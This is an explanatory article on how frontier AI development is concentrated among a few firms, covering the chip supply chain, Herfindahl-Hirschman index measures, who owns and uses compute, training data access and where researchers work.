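# Concentration of frontier AI development among a few companies and individuals, and the economic and political leverage it creates

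## What is concentrated, and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. It takes specialised researchers, large stores of data and enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to research, train and run models. Few companies can afford all three. These frontier developers now supply chatbots to the public, software to other businesses and services to governments. Their small number raises worries about high prices, rivals shut out of the market and undue influence over politics. A more distant and far less certain worry is that a few people could control systems much more capable than today's.

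### The developers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose launch in November 2022 started the current AI boom. The company's newest models are Astra, for the hardest projects, and Sol, for everyday work (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In the summer of 2026 it announced that it had passed one billion active users, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*OpenAI全球用户破10亿！全新模型Astra曝光，疑似GPT-6*, 2026).

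Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), while OpenAI is still private. In *AI*, the technology analyst Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and values each company at more than a trillion dollars.

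Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Google also designs AI chips, rents out data centres, and can offer Gemini to users through its own search engine and phone operating system. Meta trains its own models and builds them into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which it owns. Both companies can fund AI from advertising, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not do when they started.

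SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, makes the Grok models through the business that began as xAI. SpaceX went public in June 2026. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. Part of the AI revenue came from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

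The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They are best known abroad for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in cyber capabilities, at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The commercial gap is wider, with China's six leading AI firms together earning about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

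How many developers belong on this list is a matter of judgement. Parekh calls the frontier a two-horse race. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, but found only eight whose models offered the best available quality at their price. Each of these counts is defensible, and any figure for concentration depends on choosing one of them or a number in between.

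### The supply chain

Each model depends on a sequence of purchases between firms. Upstream firms supply inputs such as chips, while downstream firms build on what they have bought and are closer to the public. The table lists the stages from most upstream to most downstream.

| Stage | Examples of sellers | What they sell, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and electricity | Chinese refiners of gallium; power companies | Refined materials to chipmakers; power to chip factories and data centres |
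| Chipmaking tools | ASML; vendors of design software | Machines that print circuits, to chip factories; software, to chip designers |
| Fabrication, memory and packaging | TSMC; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Manufacturing services and fast memory, to chip designers |
| AI chips | Nvidia; Google, working with Broadcom | Processors, to data-centre owners |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Rented compute, to developers |
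| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Metered access to models, to software makers and other businesses |
| Applications | ChatGPT; coding and office assistants | Finished services, to people and organisations |

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories, so it pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to print the circuits and do the "advanced packaging" that joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC cannot print the finest circuits without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Data and researchers don't fit neatly into the sequence because developers gather or hire much of what they need directly.

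Some firms operate at several stages of the same chain, which economists call vertical integration. Google sells at four of the stages, and OpenAI sells both models and the application through which most people know them.

### Owning, using, and two kinds of power

People who say that AI "is concentrated" may mean that a few firms own an important input, use most of it, have market power, or have political power. Evidence for one of these claims usually doesn't support the others, though people often cite it as if it did.

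When SpaceX leases a data centre to Anthropic, the machines count towards SpaceX's share in a table of owners and towards Anthropic's in a table of users. Both tables are correct, but they measure different kinds of control. The user decides which models to train on the machines this year, while the owner decides who will have them after the lease ends. SpaceX has so far chosen to rent out the capacity, even though its own model, Grok, competes with Anthropic's Claude. It could in principle keep the capacity for itself, which would be a case of foreclosure, the use of control over an input or a sales channel to shut out rivals.

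Market power is the ability to set prices or terms that competition would not allow. A large company doesn't necessarily have it. Within a few days of announcing that it had a billion users, OpenAI cut the prices of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. 新智元 attributed the cuts to pressure from Anthropic. A company with market power would have had little reason to make them. But they don't prove that OpenAI lacks market power, because selling cheaply for a while is also a well-known way to win a market and charge more later.

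Leverage is broader than market power. It is the ability to change what others do by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something they need, and it can exist even when price hardly matters. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026) illustrates this with the standard result that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. Suppose gallium, a metal used in some chips, accounted for a thousandth of a chip's cost. A 10 percent rise in its price would make the chip 0.01 percent more expensive, and even a tenfold price would add only 0.9 percent. But a factory that needs gallium and can't get any makes no chips. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, so it can threaten buyers by withholding the metal. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States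 in 2024. AI chips, by contrast, are a large part of a data centre's cost, so their seller can press customers through the price as well as by choosing whom to supply first.

Finally, political power is the ability to change what public authorities decide. Akimitsu cites Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and a motive to acquire political power, so that each reinforces the other. This is plausible, but a firm can also have one without the other. ASML has no competitor in its most advanced machines, but it still needs a Dutch export licence to ship one to China. OpenAI, in the middle of its price war, was able to get policymakers in Washington to attend a private demonstration of an unreleased model. They presumably came because of what the model could do, not because OpenAI had any control over prices.

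### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's percentage share of a market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with many tiny firms scores near 0 on the index, and a market with only one firm scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring the market shares is meant to give large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40 percent of sales adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10 percent.

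In a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is their sum, 3,000. Because most people find that number hard to interpret, economists often divide 10,000 by it to get the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. This market is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 equal-sized firms.

US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, the score of about 5.6 equal firms. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission gives scores of 2,000 for five equal firms and 1,667 for six. The agencies first set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Global Legal Post reported that the second Trump administration kept the 2023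 guidelines, and that the commission's chairman cited stability as a main reason.

The threshold is used to screen mergers, a narrower purpose than its frequent quotation suggests. If a merger leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it harms competition, and the companies may try to rebut the presumption. The increase equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares. In the example above, a merger of the two smallest firms would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points and trigger the presumption. If the largest firm instead grew from 40 to 60 percent by selling a better product, the index would rise by more than 400 points, but the rule would not apply because there was no merger.

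### What the index leaves out

Akimitsu computes or collects the HHI for most stages of the AI supply chain and finds that it rises steeply towards the upstream end. Cloud services score 1,410 and chip-design software 2,030. High-bandwidth memory, which three companies supply, scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and the lithography machines that only ASML makes 10,000. Models score below 1,800 on his measure of usage. The order of the upstream stages is reliable, but some of the scores contain less information than four digits suggest. The packaging score is just the square of TSMC's market share, about 90 percent. It is a minimum because it leaves out the squared shares of the small firms that make up the rest.

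The cloud figure shows a different weakness. An index of 1,410 is equivalent to about seven equal firms, but three companies hold 63 percent of the market, so a developer that needs a very large data centre next year does not have seven comparable sellers to choose from. Sources also disagree on the share held by the three largest cloud providers. The OECD cites an estimate of 74 percent for 2023, while Akimitsu uses 2025 data that put it at 63 percent. The gap could reflect a real decline or different definitions of "cloud", and the totals alone are not enough to determine which.

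One reason economists distrust inferring market power from a high concentration index is that the index depends on how the market is defined. Carl Shapiro, whose 2019 article Akimitsu summarises, warned that a broad or national figure may not correspond to any market in which buyers choose between sellers. He added that even in a well-defined market, concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. For example, a developer whose model is plainly better will gain share and raise the index, and its customers will be better off. Also in 2019, Steven Berry and co-authors objected to reviving an older school of economics that inferred market power directly from the number and size of firms. They wanted economists to study each industry individually, examining how costs behave, how easily buyers can switch, and how prices respond when a rival enters.

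Akimitsu replies that the problem of definition doesn't arise for the stages of the AI chain, since each is a single step for which the buyer has few or no substitutes. This is convincing for lithography, because chip factories have no substitute for an extreme-ultraviolet machine. It is much less convincing for cloud services and models, where some customers can switch quickly and others have built their systems around one supplier. It also doesn't answer Shapiro's other point, because defining a market correctly doesn't explain why one firm came to dominate it. The OECD is similarly cautious about its own figures for chips and cloud services, saying that whether concentration harms competition depends on how the firms behave and whether newcomers can still challenge them over time.

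A low index can also mislead. Users may stay with a mediocre product because it came preinstalled or because moving their data is a nuisance, and market shares don't reveal either reason. Shares also don't show the effects of vertical integration. The OECD warns that firms active at several stages can favour their own products, bundle AI with services people already use and make switching harder, even while the price of models falls. But integration can also lower prices. When separate monopolies follow one another along a chain, each adds its own margin to a price that already includes the previous one's, so a single owner of both stages would generally charge less and sell more. Whichever effect is larger in AI, an index computed stage by stage will not capture it. If a cloud company with no models of its own bought the largest model developer, the HHI for cloud and the HHI for models would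 both stay the same.

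## Who owns and who uses the computing power

### Upstream chokepoints

The supply of compute is most concentrated several steps before anyone builds a data centre, in extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines (ASML), advanced packaging (TSMC) and high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). These stages score 10,000, 8,100 and 4,174 on Akimitsu's concentration index, compared with 1,410 for cloud services. The largest memory maker has about 57 percent of sales, so the score of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 22 and 21 percent.

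Market concentration is harder to measure for AI chips. Akimitsu cites analysts who give one firm, which can only be Nvidia, about 86 percent of the market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a unit equal to the peak 8-bit processing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI also estimates that all the large designers together had sold about 20 million, which puts Nvidia's share closer to two-thirds. The estimates probably differ because the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres add a great deal to the world's computing power but much less to measured chip sales.

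Akimitsu argues that the danger with these chokepoints in general, as with gallium, is losing the input rather than paying more for it. He cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters that hit suppliers also caused large losses for their customers, mostly where the input was specialised and hard to replace.

The argument fits gallium much better than memory. High-bandwidth memory makes up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By Akimitsu's cost-share rule, a 10 percent rise in memory prices adds about 6.3 percent to component costs. The price a data-centre owner pays would rise by a smaller percentage because it also includes the chip designer's margin. Still, the three memory makers can press their customers through price as well as supply.

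Losing some inputs also hurts sooner than losing others. If ASML stops supplying a factory, the factory can keep using its existing machines for as long as it can maintain them, and mainly loses the ability to expand. A chip designer that gets no memory this quarter soon has no chips to ship. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026 identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processor dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. A shortage like that is a partial version of the loss Akimitsu has in mind, because the supplier has to decide whose orders to leave unfilled.

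Electricity is a chokepoint, but no single company controls it, so Akimitsu gives it no index score. He still thinks it is becoming the input that determines who can build new data centres. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008, and projects with a combined capacity of roughly 2,600 gigawatts are in the queue.

### Who owns the chips

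Most finished AI chips go to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Meta had roughly a tenth of the world total.

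Five companies can own nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute while the concentration index stays under the US agencies' threshold of 1,800. If Google has 25 percent, Meta 10, and the other three 36 percent between them, with none of them holding more than Google, the five companies contribute between about 1,160 and 1,470 points to the index, and the smaller owners add little.

Nobody keeps a public register of who owns which AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses company revenue, earnings calls, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It then converts the count for each chip model into H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7, for example, has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI assigns the chips to owners using sellers' disclosures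 and reports of large purchases. Where an input is uncertain, it draws many values from a plausible range and reports the median result, with an interval that excludes the lowest and highest 5 percent of results.

Assigning chips to owners is the weakest step in Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the chips in an "Other" category because it cannot match their buyers to a large company. Some data centres that it credits to one technology company have co-owners, such as outside investors. Chip sellers also book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so the total includes some chips that are not yet installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Nvidia figures as the most reliable and those for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least.

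The rise from 63 to 71 percent is less certain than the 71 percent figure itself. The 63 percent figure depends heavily on chips bought in 2022 and 2023, years for which Epoch AI had little evidence about how Nvidia's sales were divided among the hyperscalers. Epoch AI also counts Amazon's own chips only from 2024, which would somewhat understate the hyperscalers' early share.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that another 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached the country in breach of US export controls, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately uses customs records to trace where chips ended up, and attributes about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 to China and 72 percent to the United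 States. Location and ownership can differ, since American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent compute outside China. On any of these figures, China as a whole has far less compute than Google.

The hyperscalers have paid for their position with capital spending. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* expected this to total nearly $700 billion for the year, some of it for leases, power contracts and maintenance, and reported that even that would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* also found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or bring in outside investors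 to keep building at the same pace.

Chip sales have kept growing since the period covered by the ownership estimates, though more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. The compute in newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Epoch AI, October 2026). *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives an earlier estimate of faster growth, but for the total stock of compute since 2022, including the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock's growth rate will approach the same level.

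Shipments of Google's TPU chips have recently grown faster than the rest of the market. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPU capacity in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, according to the November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Google's share of ownership may not have jumped, however, because Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs for itself in 2026.

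All of these comparisons use chips' rated speeds, but real performance also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A company with newer chips may therefore be able to serve more customers than its share of H100-equivalents suggests.

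### Who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Building that much capacity would have cost it more than $70 billion, over four times its reported compute bill for the year. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead rented nearly all of their compute, mostly from hyperscalers, so they hardly appear in tables of compute owners.

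Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five developers with the most compute were using in December 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
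| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres |

OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company reported using 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, calculates how many chips the power could run, and adds up their speeds. It allows a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's numbers include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips. As a check, it separately estimated the total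 from OpenAI's cloud bills and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in how the comparison looked. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's reported 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Both could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. Some physical evidence also supports the estimate. One Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

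The estimate for Google DeepMind involves more guesswork. Epoch AI starts with the nearly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69 percent were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research accounted for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, an average of 46 percent, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The true share could plausibly range from a third to two-thirds. Meta's share is similarly uncertain because the company runs large models to choose posts and advertisements as well as to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI gives Meta's laboratory about half of the working chips and calls its range for that share "vibe-sy". The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the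 largest user.

The compute of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is the easiest for outsiders to check because most of it is in two data centres near Memphis. Even so, Epoch AI's launch post and documentation give slightly different median estimates, 615,000 and 635,000. All five numbers describe the compute available to a developer, including rented chips that sit idle.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. In its main scenario, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to operation, which puts 16 million in use and the five developers' share at 38 percent. With a six-month delay, about 12 million were in use and the share was 51 percent. If every chip sold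 was already running, the share was 31 percent.

The five developers' share is therefore probably under half. If the delays that Epoch AI later assumed for Google and Meta applied worldwide, the working total would be 14 or 15 million and the share 41 to 44 percent. The share would reach 55 percent of the 16 million only if all five developers were at the top of their intervals, and it would be surprising if every estimate were that far off in the same direction. Counting the compute that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services might add as much as 5 percentage points.

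Google and Meta used much of the rest for their existing business of recommending content and placing advertisements. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and models for images, video, biology and robotics also used compute. Epoch AI does not yet publish estimates for individual Chinese developers, but at the end of 2025 China's total legally acquired compute was less than OpenAI alone was using.

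The developers now spend far more on compute than they did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, compares this with $433 million in all of 2023 and finds that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year. Anthropic used to spend less than half as much as OpenAI and is now much closer to matching it, although OpenAI's rate by the third quarter was probably above its average for the year.

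Anthropic's compute grew less than its spending, however. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices well above those in multi-year contracts. Spending rose to 58 percent of revenue, from 48 percent in the second quarter. SpaceX leased capacity to Anthropic but built so quickly that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available by mid-2026, well above its December figure.

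### Could two developers absorb most of the supply?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, if the medians and the 16 million total are right. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen next by starting from 20 percent and supposing that the two developers quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

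share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share is about 41 percent after two and a half years and about 84 percent after five. It would pass 100 percent after roughly 5.6 years, so the assumptions cannot all hold for that long.

The trouble starts before the limit is reached. In the first year, everyone else's compute can grow by a factor of 2.75 while the world total triples. By the fifth year it can grow by a factor of only 1.28, because the two developers are taking nearly all of the new supply. Google and Meta own their chips, so they don't have to accept such slow growth for their own laboratories or for the advertising systems that earn most of their money.

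The autumn figures imply that the two developers would reach the limit of world compute sooner. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Li found for the past year, and the two developers still quadruple theirs annually, their share doubles in about 19 months and reaches 100 percent in less than four years. There is reason to expect their growth to slow, because the memory and packaging factories that limited chip production in 2025 would have to expand much faster to keep up. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30 percent that year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

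Money is the other constraint. Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 percent of US economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if total supply nearly quadruples too. Even with better chips, AI capital spending would have to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, or about 12 percent of current US output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

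Anthropic has already committed to some of this expansion. Rubio-Licht (2026), citing the company's filing, reported in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The full sum equals about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Most of that revenue depends on how much customers use, and much of it is not covered by long-term contracts, so a fall in demand could leave Anthropic unable to pay for compute it has committed to buy. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, who studied the company's plans in August 2026, nevertheless thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

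Compute would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, because each year's budget would buy additional chips, and each generation would be faster than the last. The two developers' share of compute could stop rising well below 84 percent while the amount they control keeps increasing.

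## Data and researchers

Besides compute, frontier developers need training data and researchers who know how to use it. Both are harder to count than chips, and much of the evidence about them comes from contracts, lawsuits and reported job offers.

### Where training data comes from

The first large language models learned mostly from public web pages, which developers could copy almost for free. Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned in *Concentrating Intelligence* that high-quality public text would soon run out. Many websites also try to keep out crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. In mid-2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, began blocking training crawlers by default on new sites.

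Few sites block Google's crawler, Googlebot, because it gathers pages for search as well as for AI. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that Google supplies about 88 percent of referral traffic, so a site that disappears from its search results loses most of those visitors. Palmieri and Hufnagel, in *Google's AI advantage*, used two months of Cloudflare's records to compare crawlers. Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many different pages as Anthropic's crawler, 1.8 times as many as OpenAI's, and three times as many as Meta's. It reached more than 700 times as many as the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its archive away.

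Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and wants regulators to make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers by purpose, so it has a stake in these comparisons. Some crawlers may reach fewer pages because their owners don't send them to more. But if the figures are roughly right, the gap in web access between the biggest developers and small ones is much larger than the gap between Google and OpenAI or Anthropic.

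Publishers that block crawlers can sell access instead. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let Meta use its content for up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). That is a small bill for a frontier developer. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $62 million a day. Yet Anthropic did not pay a news publisher until November 2026, when it signed a deal with the Associated Press. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company had until then bet that its training was covered by fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

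Most recent licences between publishers and AI companies add little to training data. Rob Kelly, who tracks these agreements, had logged 99 by September 2026 and sees training rights fading from them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Publishers commonly sell the right for a chatbot to consult their articles when it answers a question, and some charge by use. Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence under which a publisher may earn less when an AI product only checks a fact against the publisher's article (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, 2026).

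*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that people and organisations who produce information should bargain together to limit AI companies' power. Publishers have begun to organise, and the *New York Times* has joined SPUR, a coalition seeking common licensing standards (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Collective bargaining would probably win publishers better terms, but a large fixed fee could reduce the number of developers because only the richest could pay it. Charging by use avoids most of that problem.

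How much developers must license depends on the courts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the case. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In February 2025, a Delaware court rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing legal-research tool.

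Anthropic's settlement equalled about 24 days of its compute costs in the second quarter of 2026. It was nearly five times the total spending of MiniMax, a Chinese developer, in the first nine months of 2025. Under the same law, a developer with Anthropic's revenue can survive a mistake that would bankrupt a newcomer.

Some companies have large stores of data because people use their platforms. Google has search queries, emails and videos, Meta has social media posts, and SpaceX has posts on X. Korinek and Vipra see this as a reason for developers to join with large technology companies. Privacy law can strengthen the advantage by restricting transfers between companies while leaving the original holder with its data. Holding data doesn't automatically give a company the right to train on it, but in May 2025 a German appeal court refused to stop Meta from training on its European users' public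 posts. Companies that want another platform's data have to negotiate for it. Reddit, a discussion site, licensed its posts to Google in 2024 for a reported $60 million a year, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly taking them without permission.

Records of how people use a model go to its developer first. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic introduced a similar choice in August 2025. Both exclude business customers' data by default, so Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, may collect less usable data than one would expect from its revenue. These records have no market price, and developers obtain them by offering a free or cheap service.

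Anyone with enough money can buy purpose-built training tasks. A typical task puts the model in a copy of a website or a software project, lets it attempt a job many times, and scores the results automatically. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. *The Information* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade tasks, said in 2025 that it paid them an average of more than $85 an hour.

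Developers can also train on text that models generate. Korinek and Vipra point out that developers who use text from their own model are in effect replacing data with compute. They cite an outside estimate, made before GPT-5's release, that about 70 percent of the model's training data would be synthetic. A lagging developer can cheaply copy some of a rival model's abilities by training on its output, a practice called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models this way, but the ban is hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

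Using a theoretical model, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) finds that better AI mostly helps companies that already have a lot of data, because raw data is of little use to a company without the means to process it. In the model, access to data that someone else has processed can substitute for compute and make a market less concentrated. Answers from a rival's frontier AI are a good example of such data, which helps explain why they are so valuable.

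### The data feedback loop

Usage data could widen a developer's early lead. People who use a model produce data, the developer uses that data to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. *Regulating the Feedback Effect* treats this loop as a new cause of market concentration and proposes legally requiring companies to share data.

The loop does not always favour the leader. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) surveys the economic theory, and Korinek and Vipra take from it the result that learning from data can help the company that is behind, provided that the returns to more data fall fast enough. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends on the number of useful records *n*, in millions:

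quality = 100 × *n* / (*n* + 10)

A leader with 90 million records scores 90 for quality, and a laggard with 10 million scores 50. If the leader collects another 50 million and the laggard another 10 million, the leader gains 3.3 points and the laggard 16.7. The gap shrinks from 40 points to about 27, even though the leader collected five times as many new records. The laggard also gains more from each new customer, so it has more reason to cut its price. If quality instead rose in proportion to the number of records, the same additions would make the gap 50% larger.

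A company that is behind still needs users, and Gans concedes in *Is market power in AI inevitable?* that getting people to start using a system is hard. Companies that own platforms can do this more easily, and they can also give their models access to existing users' emails and documents. Gans calls such information "input data" because a model needs it to do a particular job well rather than to learn in general. He argues that lasting market power will depend largely on whether companies can trade data with one another.

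There is little evidence on how strong the data feedback loop is. The International Center for Law & Economics finds little empirical support for data network effects in general, though it is an advocacy centre that usually opposes stronger antitrust enforcement. Korinek and Vipra think usage data matters for language models but is not the main source of improvement. The early history supports their view. OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4. Google and Meta had far more personal data than OpenAI but were slow to build good language models.

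That history may be less relevant to AI agents, which carry out long tasks for their users. The record of an agent's work often shows whether the task succeeded, so it could be more useful for training than an ordinary conversation.

### Where researchers work and what they earn

In the United States and Canada, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022. Korinek and Vipra worry that this trend will leave universities with too few researchers to teach the next generation.

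 Pay is one reason to leave, and compute is another.

Universities can't match the companies on data or researchers. Nur Ahmed and co-authors reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's AI models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones by 2021. When Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers in 2024, most had access to between one and eight processors at a time. Marciniak argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best systems. Cloud credits and partnerships help, but they make universities dependent on the companies whose claims they might want to test.

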